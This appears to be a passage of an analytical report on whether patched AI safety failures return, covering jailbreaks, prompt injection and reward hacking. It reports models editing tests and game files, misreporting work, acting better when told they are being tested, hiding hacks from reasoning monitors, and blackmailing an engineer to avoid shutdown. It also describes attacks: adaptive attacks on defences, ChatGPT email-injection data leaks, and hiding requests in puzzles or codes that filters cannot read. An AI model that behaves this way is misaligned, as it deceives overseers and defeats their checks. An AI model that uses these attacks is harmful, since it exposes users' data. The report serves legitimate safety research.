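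Formal safety practices are also a poor guide to which developers close known jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026, but Google's model did far worse on the leaderboard than the other two companies' models. Meta got a D+ and had no channel for reporting jailbreaks, yet its model Muse Spark 1.1 resisted Barton-Cooper's prompt.

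### Time, effort and priorities

The remaining explanation is the work each developer has done on its safeguards. Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the older one in about 10 minutes, using a public attack they already knew, but needed more than seven hours to break the newer one. He credits targeted investment, such as separate classifiers and extra training, and doesn't think greater capability was the main cause. Within a single model, his team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful subjects. These are rough measures from one team, which still broke every model it tested.

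The timing also fits. Anthropic deployed its classifiers in May 2025 and OpenAI added layered defences to ChatGPT Agent that July, so both had worked on these safeguards for a year or more before FAR.AI's test. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that a developer needs to start work about a year before it wants reliable safeguards in a product. He said developers began with biology partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it. Small safety teams may never have made chemistry, nuclear weapons and explosives a top priority.

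Developers can give the same finding very different priority. Gleave said that one developer had told FAR.AI a serious universal jailbreak was "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of output as an emergency. Google can afford better safeguards, so its results seem to reflect a choice about where to spend money more than a lack of money. But nobody outside these companies can compare their safety budgets, and inferring effort from good results would be circular. The dates of the defences and the differences between subjects are better evidence.

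Some subjects are also harder to protect. Biology has fairly clear boundaries between school-level knowledge, research with risks, and help that no model should give. In chemistry, as in cybersecurity, legitimate and harmful requests overlap, because ordinary industry uses many of the manufacturing methods behind chemical weapons. This overlap can't fully account for the weak models' failures, because the harmful purpose was explicit in half of FAR.AI's requests. Even an attack that succeeded on every technical request had to succeed on at least half of the explicitly harmful ones to reach the 75% threshold.

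Strong safeguards can also block harmless requests, which the leaderboard doesn't measure, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Gleave, who praises Fable 5's defences, said that when he asked it how sake is fermented, it treated this as a dangerous biology question and passed him to an older model. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that also rewards models for answering harmless requests. Customers can use such an index to see whether a developer has closed a jailbreak precisely or made its model refuse everything similar.

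Differences between developers remain in newer models. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, a single jailbreak attempt about chemical weapons has a 5.7% chance of succeeding against Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker with twelve tries would succeed at least once about 51% of the time on the Google model and 16% on OpenAI's. Gemini 4 Neon did no better on biological weapons, at 6.2%. Gray Swan used different attacks from FAR.AI's, so these figures can't show whether Google has improved on chemistry or got worse on biology.

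## When one attack is patched, does another take its place?

Another attack usually takes its place, as long as somebody keeps looking. A developer patches the instance or the technique, and an attacker then finds another way to exploit the same underlying weakness. Researchers saw this cycle in image classifiers years before it happened in ChatGPT, and they have measured it round by round in a program that plays Go. A patch can still help if it makes the next attack harder to find, which seems to have happened with some models.

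### Altered images

An adversarial example is an input altered to make an AI system get it wrong. An attacker might change the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, yet the classifier labels it a lorry. Researchers proposed many defences, and other researchers kept breaking them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly defeated defences published at leading conferences. They cite a 2018 paper by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner and a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, among others.

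The standard attack calculates which small change to the pixels would push the classifier furthest towards a wrong answer, makes that change, and repeats. Some defences made this calculation unreliable without making the classifier better at recognising altered images. These defences looked strong in tests that used the standard attack, but an attacker who understood the defence could do the calculation another way. Athalye and colleagues called this problem "obfuscated gradients".

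Developers gave image classifiers meaningful protection by generating new attacks throughout training, each aimed at the current version of the classifier. The protection covered the kinds of alteration used in those attacks. Classifiers trained on a fixed set of altered images were still easy to fool with new ones. The success of the first method shows that developers can make real progress against a narrow, well-defined threat, but jailbreaks and prompt injections are much harder to define because an attacker can write anything.

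### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, think researchers forgot this history when they turned to language models. Many tested a new defence only against a fixed list of old attacks. Others ran a general-purpose attack program with little computing power and without adapting it to the defence.

The team took 12 defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections and chose an attack to suit each one. Their automated attacks wrote candidate prompts, scored the system's responses, and used the most promising prompts to write the next batch. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break some of the defences by hand. These are some of the results for the automated attacks:

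| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of prompt injection | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| PromptGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Over 90% |
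| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | 71% |

Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign. Anyone who tested only these attacks would have concluded that the failure had almost disappeared.

In many of these cases, attackers did not need new techniques. When a defence only added text to the prompt, Nasr and colleagues found no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with it and without it. These defences blocked particular wordings, which this report earlier called instances, but attackers could still use the same techniques with other wordings.

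Another defence, MELON, relies partly on attackers not knowing the prompt it uses to check the model's behaviour. Automated attacks beat it 76% of the time without any information about the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Publishing a defence can therefore help attackers, although secrecy gave MELON little protection.

People also found attacks that programs missed. The competitors collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of cases, while an automated search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares hundreds of people with one method, so it doesn't show that a typical person does better than the software. But a large group of determined people can break a defence that withstands an automated attack designed for it.

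These results don't apply directly to the best commercial systems. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested defences one at a time, whereas large developers combine several and can ban accounts that keep triggering them. The team also got past combinations of detectors, but it gave its attackers plenty of computing power because it wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not what resources an attacker would need. It still recommends detectors as one part of a defence, since they stop some unsophisticated attacks.

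### Teaching KataGo to defend itself

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, had a weakness that an amateur could exploit. Yet the cycle of patches and new attacks should be easier to end in Go, because the rules are fixed, an attacker can make only legal moves, and the best programs play far better than any human.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat KataGo. The program's main strategy, the cyclic attack, is to capture a ring of KataGo's stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to use the attack without a computer's help and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

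Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, studied the attempts to fix this weakness. (The team included Gleave, whose non-profit later produced the jailbreak leaderboard.) KataGo improves by playing against itself. In December 2022, its developer began starting 0.08% of these games from positions based on the cyclic attack, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

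The original attacker could no longer win, but retrained versions could. The results depend on how much KataGo searches before each move, measured in "visits". KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the patch | 4,096 | Original cyclic attack | 97% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic attack | 47% |
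| December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained cyclic attack | 65% |
| December 2023 | 512 | Gift attack | 91% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | Retrained cyclic attack | 56% |

The gift attack was new. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. Training this attacker took only 6% as much computing as training the version of KataGo it beat. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to the practice games. Tseng and colleagues then trained the attacker that beat the May 2024 version.

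KataGo therefore shows both displacement, in the gift attack, and persistence, in the cyclic attacks, a single technique that survived every patch. Each new version of the cyclic attack changed the size and shape of the ring or the stones inside it. To a human player, these versions differ only slightly and are no harder to defend against, but what KataGo had learned about one kind of ring didn't reliably carry over to the next.

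Perhaps the developer hadn't trained KataGo enough against the attacks. To test this, Tseng and colleagues started with the undefended 2022 version and ran nine rounds of training. In each round, they trained KataGo against the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its practice games against an attacker, a far larger share than in the official training.

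With enough search, the final version lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had practised against, but it was still vulnerable to new ones. The ninth attacker, trained against this final version, won 42% of games even when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Another attacker, which started from an early version of the original attacker and hadn't faced the intermediate versions of KataGo, won 81% of games at 512 visits. It used less than 5% as much computing as the program it beat.

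The team also built a professional-level Go program on a different type of neural network to test whether the original design was the cause, but cyclic attacks beat that program too. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that expose its mistakes. If so, training on more examples of the cyclic attack wouldn't remove the cause. These tests cover versions of KataGo up to May 2024, so they can't show whether later ones are safer.

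### Two leaks from ChatGPT

The cycle also occurs in products that handle private data. In 2025, the security company Radware found that an attacker could steal information from a ChatGPT user's Gmail account by sending a single email with hidden instructions. If the user had connected the account to ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, the agent could read the instructions while working through the inbox and send private details to the attacker. The user didn't have to click on anything. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) names the flaw and describes it as the first of its kind in ChatGPT, because the data leaked from the service itself.

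Radware reported the ShadowLeak flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). Radware published its findings on 18 September.

ShadowLeak stole data by getting ChatGPT to add it to a web address and then open that address. OpenAI then stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, even when explicitly told to, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. The researcher who summarised this patch then bypassed it with an attack that leaked data without altering an address, which Radware called ZombieAgent. Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI in September 2025, and OpenAI patched it in mid-December, according to eWeek's *A ‘Zombie’ AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*.

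The August patch blocked one way for data to leak. It did not fix the cause, because ChatGPT could still mistake text in an email for an instruction from its user. Blocking leaks is still a reasonable strategy, in line with OpenAI's general advice to limit what a fooled agent can do. But it works only if the developer finds every way for data to leak, and an outsider found another within about two months.

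Public disclosure had little to do with either patch. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak after a private report, about six weeks before Radware published. The flaw looked fixed on publication day, but OpenAI received a report of the bypass that same month. The first repair took about seven weeks and the second about three months, but two repairs are too few to suggest a trend.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, describes the new model as significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. A more robust model would address the cause more directly than a rule about web addresses. But the overview gives no success rate for prompt injections, and any such rate would depend on whether the attackers had adapted to the new model.

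### Does each round cost the attacker more?

Even if attackers always find another way in, patches may make the search slower and more expensive. The best-known evidence is a comparison by Davies's team, in which the first model took about 10 minutes to break and the second took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. In both cases, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the testers were looking for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to help with biological misuse.

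A published attack was enough for the first model, but the testers had to invent one for the second. The 40-fold increase therefore reflects both the newer model's resistance to the known attacks they might have used and the hours it took to develop a new one. Nobody timed the testers inventing a jailbreak for the first model, so the increase doesn't show that inventing one became 40 times harder.

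The institute doesn't name the models either, so they may come from different companies. If so, some of the increase would reflect differences between developers rather than progress over time. The figure may also be too low, because the testers had six more months of experience when they attacked the second model, which should have made them faster. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack.

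The institute's 2026 results appear in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's safety tests. The institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds, and OpenAI improved the safeguards after each set of findings. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks, often within hours. These seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some worked on long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks in the institute's reports, but the institute still expected further testing to find similar ones.

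That is the patch-and-bypass cycle in a leading commercial model, but it doesn't mean safeguards had weakened since the 7-hour result. The earlier test concerned biology, which developers often defend more heavily. The GPT-5.6 Sol testers could also see the exact wording of OpenAI's rules, the reasoning of the model that screened conversations, and which messages the classifiers flagged, none of which a real attacker would see. An outsider would probably need longer, though nobody has measured how much longer.

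OpenAI had searched for universal jailbreaks itself, using over 700,000 hours of GPU time on automated attacks, and four private organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month. OpenAI measured its best automated jailbreak on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking turned off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without it. With blocking turned on, the model solved 10.0% with the jailbreak at first and none after further patches. The patches completely fixed that jailbreak, but the institute kept finding others for the same model. Similarly, GPT-5.6 Sol's clean result on FAR.AI's leaderboard didn't rule out the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention.

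Tseng and colleagues' Go experiment is one of the few cases in which researchers measured how much computing an attacker needed to beat the same system before and after a series of patches. When KataGo used 256 search visits per move, a new attacker needed about 500 days of GPU time to start winning more than 60% of its games against the version that had been through nine rounds of defence. That was less than the original attacker had needed to learn to exploit the undefended version. When KataGo used more computing to search before each move, however, the defended version was harder to attack than the original.

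More recent figures suggest progress in language models, at least against known attacks. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got past the model's own refusals fell by about four-fifths. OpenAI also checks that jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing don't work on Astra. This could prevent the kind of relapse that Liu and colleagues found in GPT-3.5, where protection against jailbreaks largely vanished in a later version. But Nasr and colleagues' results show that success against old attacks doesn't reliably predict how a model will do when attackers adapt.

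### An argument that filters must have gaps

So far, the evidence that attacks never run out is that people keep finding them. Cryptographers have now tried to prove it for one common kind of defence, filters that check a request before it reaches the model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* explains the work, whose researchers include Shafi Goldwasser and Greg Gluch of the University of California, Berkeley.

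A filter has to be faster and cheaper to run than the model it protects, or it would add too much delay and expense. The proof uses that difference with a time-lock puzzle, a way of scrambling a message so that recovering it takes a known amount of computing. Suppose the bookshop's filter can spend one second on each request, while the assistant behind it can spend several minutes. A customer locks the words "name the murderer" in a puzzle that takes one minute to solve. The filter can't solve it in time, so it can't distinguish the request from a random number. The assistant has time to unlock the request and answers it.

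The shop could block everything that looks random, but harmless requests can contain random numbers too. Language models use such numbers to vary their answers, and some let the user choose them. The filter can't distinguish a number that hides a forbidden request from one that hides nothing, so it has to let some forbidden requests through or block harmless ones as well. A better-trained filter would have the same problem as long as it had less computing power than the model.

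The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The filter uses less computing than the model. A filter with as much computing as the model could solve the puzzle, but it might cost as much to run.
- There is no shortcut for solving the puzzle. Cryptographers have studied such puzzles extensively, but their security rests on mathematical problems that people believe to be hard.
- The model is able to solve the puzzle and willing to answer. A model that unlocked the request could still recognise it as forbidden and refuse.
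- The defence works from outside the model. Gluch described the question as whether developers can control models externally "without understanding how they work inside".

Some current defences don't quite fit the last assumption. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If they detect signs of a harmful answer, the system pauses the output while a second check determines whether to block it. A hidden request might get past an input filter and still trigger these classifiers when the model starts to answer. But the classifiers also use less computing power than the model, and the cryptographers say their result applies whenever a developer devotes less computing power to safety than to capability. The institute's repeated success against GPT-5.6 Sol shows that these defences also had gaps in practice.

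The proof matters more because exploiting such a gap doesn't take a cryptographer. In October 2025, another group that included Jaiden Fairoze, also at Berkeley, demonstrated a much simpler version by hiding requests in an elementary code that models could read but their filters couldn't. It worked on Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, and Fairoze said the group hadn't needed any real cryptography. A developer can patch that particular code by making the filter a little more powerful, but according to the proof, some harder puzzle will still get through.

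### When a higher price is enough

Developers argue that safeguards can be useful even if they can be broken. OpenAI accepts that universal jailbreaks probably exist for every model, and aims to make finding one take considerable time and effort. The question is then how much time and effort an attack takes, and whether the people who would misuse the model can manage it.

Even imperfect blocking can make a long task hard for an attacker to finish. OpenAI estimates that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. Suppose each exchange has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards, independently of the others, and a single block ends the attempt. The chance of completing 50 exchanges is then 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Universal jailbreaks remove most of this protection because they work at every step, so OpenAI concentrates on finding and blocking them.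 Banning accounts also makes attacks more work, since an attacker who fails repeatedly has to keep creating new ones.

The number of times an attacker can use a jailbreak matters as well. If it costs F to find, r to run each time, and works n times before the developer blocks it, then:

average cost per use = F/n + r

Suppose a jailbreak costs $7,000 to find and $1 to run. If it works 10,000 times, each use costs $1.70 on average. If the developer blocks it after 10 uses, each use costs $701. Fast patching can therefore raise the cost per use even if the next jailbreak is no harder to find. This works only if the developer notices the jailbreak and can patch every copy of the model.

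Nasr and colleagues doubt that a defence should count as secure because breaking it takes a modest amount of work. Cryptographers call a system secure when breaking it would require a calculation that no existing computer could finish. They would not use the word in the same sense for a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day. A day's work by an expert may be a serious obstacle for a criminal with no technical skills, but a government could easily arrange it.

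The price can also fall suddenly. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack costing about $330 to run had beaten an Anthropic defence that human testers had fully broken only once in over 3,700 hours. Developing the attack took months, so F was high even though r was low, but anyone who obtains the method can avoid most of the development cost. The institute therefore withheld some details and told Anthropic and OpenAI about the attack before publishing, and both companies developed specific countermeasures.

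Anthropic's draft severity scale gives a lower score to a jailbreak that takes months of specialist work to find, which is reasonable only while the method stays secret.

Stronger safeguards can block users' harmless requests as well as attacks. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cyberattacks, so its classifiers still block some harmless requests. They do so less often than Fable 5's did at launch, which suggests that a developer can sometimes make a defence both stronger and more precise. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but that doesn't rule one out.

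The UK institute argues most directly for delay. It doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, partly because the cost of building a model with a given ability falls quickly, so less careful developers will eventually build one too. But strong defences on the most capable models can create what it calls an "adaptation buffer", a period in which defenders can use or prepare for an ability before most attackers get it. Software companies could use this period to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own products. A jailbreak that later helped an attacker search for the same vulnerabilities would be much less useful, even if it worked perfectly.

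## Do models stop reward hacking once a hack is known?

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there to hit them repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

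A developer who sees a hack like this can usually block it. On a recent test, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked much less than other companies' models. But blocking one hack doesn't remove the incentive that led to it, and some of the apparent progress may come from models recognising when they are being tested.

### Why the incentive survives the patch

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score stands in for what the developer wants, so if a shortcut scores better than real work, training makes the model more likely to take the shortcut.

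Suppose a model can honestly solve 30% of a set of programming problems. It can also pass 95% of them by editing the tests, or 80% by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. If the developer notices the first shortcut and locks the test files, the second shortcut then scores best. To make honest work the best strategy, the developer has to close every shortcut the model can find that succeeds more than 30% of the time. This is more difficult with harder problems, because they lower the honest success rate without necessarily making the shortcuts less effective.

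This resembles the cycle of patches and new jailbreaks, except that no attacker is involved. A model can find a reward hack during training even if nobody has described it. Publishing a hack therefore does less to spread it than publishing a jailbreak does, and it can help other developers whose graders have the same weakness.

Some loopholes do have a general solution. The boat's targets were an example of reward shaping, which means giving points for steps towards a goal as well as for reaching it. DeepMind (2020) explained that these extra points can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". In the simplest version of a potential-based rule, the bonus for a move is:

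bonus = Φ(new position) − Φ(old position)

Here Φ is a measure of progress, such as the percentage of the course completed. A boat that goes from 40% to 50% gains 10 points, and loses them if it drifts back. Any full circle ends where it began, so its bonuses add up to zero. This removes the incentive to circle anywhere on the course, so it fixes the technique as well as the instance in one lagoon. But the rule needs a reliable measure of progress, which exists for a racecourse but not for a task like "write software that the customer will be happy with".

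### Newer models that hacked more

In June 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported unusually high rates of reward hacking on RE-Bench, its set of research engineering tasks. OpenAI's o3 was especially likely to exploit the test set-up instead of doing the work, according to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*. The hacks METR found included tampering with the clock function to trick the scoring program.

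Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models play chess against Stockfish, a program they couldn't beat fairly. Ward (2026) reports in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* that o3 hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won normally. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs.

A smaller test, *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, adapted scenarios from both organisations. Again, o3 hacked most, often even when instructed not to, and o1-preview came second. Claude 3.7 hacked more than the older Claude 3.5 or the newer Claude Opus 4.

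Reward hacking sometimes increased in newer models, rising from o1-preview to o3 and from Claude 3.5 to 3.7 before falling in Opus 4. Developers had known about the general problem for at least nine years by then, but it still appeared in new tasks.

### Tasks with no honest solution

Deciding whether a solution is a hack often takes judgement. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoided this by using tasks that were impossible to pass honestly. The researchers took programming tasks from two established benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, if the instructions asked for a function that doubles a number, an altered test might require it to turn 2 into 5. They told models to follow the instructions when the two conflicted and not to change the tests. A model that did this would fail, so any pass was a hack.

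GPT-5 passed 76% of one set of impossible tasks drawn from real software projects, but only 2.9% of short programming puzzles altered in the same way. More capable models generally hacked more, but Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 hacked less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. OpenAI's newer models improved less over its older ones.

The Claude comparison is fairly strong evidence of progress because every model faced the same tasks. But a pass rate counts only successful hacks, so some weaker models may look better than they should because their attempts to hack failed.

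Zhong and colleagues also tested several ways to reduce hacking. The percentages below come from tasks whose tests contradicted one another:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short puzzles | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, and o3 from over 85% to 33% |
| Stricter instructions, software projects | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help, software projects | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, and o3 from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
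| Hiding the tests | Successful hacks fell to near zero, but models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks |
| Making the tests read-only | Models could no longer succeed by editing tests, but other hacks still worked |

The stricter instructions told models to stop and point out any faulty test. They almost eliminated GPT-5's hacking on the puzzles but made little difference in the larger projects, so a developer who checked only the puzzles would have thought the problem was solved.

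Read-only tests helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1. Over 79% of the hacks by Claude models involved editing the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of hacks, with each of the four kinds that Zhong and colleagues identified making up more than 14% of the total. Locking the test files immediately blocks one technique, but a model that can use several can switch to another.

These changes made hacking harder or gave the model an acceptable alternative, without altering the model itself. They are useful to anyone running an AI agent. But GPT-5's hacking rate depended heavily on the wording of its instructions, so it still tended to hack when the wording became less strict.

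### The figures for 2026

A year after METR's report on o3, models were still reward hacking. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and recorded the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had evaluated with the same standard agent software. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in its intermediate submissions, the model hid code that revealed information about a task's secret tests. METR may have become better at detecting hacks, which would raise the detected rate for newer models.

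Results from late 2026 look much better for OpenAI and Anthropic. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the reward-hacking test in the hazard tracker that Gray Swan launched in December. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven lowest rates all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, asks whether such progress means the end of reward hacking.

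GPT-5's 76% in 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% come from tests that measured different behaviour, so the drop doesn't show that OpenAI has almost solved the problem. *ImpossibleBench* gave models programming tasks that they could pass only by hacking. Gray Swan used 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and its definition of reward hacking includes crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in a shared file store, and it deletes a large file that another team is still using. This would not count as a hack in *ImpossibleBench*. The Gray Swan results are better suited to comparing the models it tested with each other than with models from 2025.

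A closer comparison is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which a researcher at Goodhart Labs tested in November 2026 on honeypots, environments that tempt a model to take a shortcut. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 hacked in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model.

The researcher then chose one honeypot on which Fable models often hacked and added a sentence saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour:

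| Model | Hacking rate without the sentence | Hacking rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The first column suggests real improvement between versions, since Fable 5.2 hacked less often in the same environment with the same instructions. But the second column shows that Fable 5.2 hacked far less when told it was in a test, so it might also hold back when it recognises a test without being told. In that case, honeypots would underestimate how often it hacks in ordinary work.

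Fable 5.2 did hack on a public benchmark task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap. The researcher tentatively concluded that it exploited weak graders and overstated its results about as much as Opus 5.5, and that the large improvement was limited to honeypots. In some flagged runs, the numbers in its description of the solution differed from those in its code, so the hacks at first looked like grader errors. These tests took only a couple of days and covered few environments, so they are a reason to doubt the lowest hacking rates but not to reject them.

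### Training on cases like the test

A developer can train the model to behave differently instead of closing loopholes one by one. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared narrow and broad versions of this approach at Anthropic. The paper studied misconduct such as blackmail and sabotage rather than reward hacking, but it addressed the same question of whether fixing a known failure also prevents similar ones.

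In 2025, Anthropic had published a set of fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by doing something unethical. In one, some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 extra training and measured its average rate of misconduct across three such dilemmas. The amount of training text is in tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

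| Extra training | Tokens | Misconduct on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person facing a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The last two methods looked equally good on these dilemmas. But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did better in those audits, even though its training included no cases of an AI facing the dilemma itself.

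Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model Anthropic released, showed the same pattern. It had trained on artificial dilemmas similar to the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate on the test was near zero. In situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on those dilemmas. Opus 4.5 may have been better for other reasons too, so the controlled experiment is stronger evidence.

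In the terms used for jailbreaks, narrow training fixed the technique. It worked on unseen dilemmas only if they resembled the training data. The cause persisted, and the original test could no longer detect it. Kutasov and colleagues think direct training makes sense for some narrow problems, such as a specific jailbreak, but object to it when the test represents a much broader failure.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, described four more failures in models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. These failures don't establish displacement, in which new misconduct replaces blackmail, because the researchers tested different situations and earlier models might have failed in them too. To show displacement, they would have to run the new scenarios on models from before and after the repair.

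### A penalty that hid the hacks

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can expose a hack. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that another model could detect hacks much better by reading this reasoning than by looking only at actions and answers. If a developer penalises a model for reasoning about hacks, the model can avoid the penalty either by not hacking or by hacking without mentioning it.

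Google found by accident that training can encourage a model to hack without mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning over the run, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

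The large fall in hacking-related terms was misleading, because most of the model's hacks were still open at the end of the run. For a rough calculation, suppose the run began with 100 hacks in a given number of attempts, and the 26% increase refers to the number of hacks. About 11 of these were silent and 89 were open. By the end there were 126 hacks, of which 46 were silent and 80 were open. Silent hacks had roughly quadrupled, while open ones had fallen by only about 10%.

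In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not produce a released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Google gave the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

In this unusual kind of displacement, the model may keep using the same shortcut on the same task, but silently instead of openly. This leaves the developer worse off than before, because the hacks continue and are harder to find.

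Hidden hacks can occur without any such penalty. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek V4 Pro, found that when models misreported their work, their reasoning often contained no plan to deceive anyone, and they typically wrote only that they would summarise what they had done. In *ImpossibleBench*, AI monitors caught 86–89% of hacks on short puzzles but only 42–65% in larger software projects. Measured hacking rates can therefore fall either because models hack less or because monitors miss more hacks.

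### Learning what the grader wants

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a deeper cause by asking whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do the task, or to work out what its grader rewards and do that. A good grader rewards doing the task, so the two usually look the same, and the researchers had to make them conflict to tell them apart.

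They took versions of o3 from different points in a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. For each version, they made two copies and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor:

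| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A general tendency to obey the documents doesn't explain this well. In separate tests of coding style, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership, but its choices changed little when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities.

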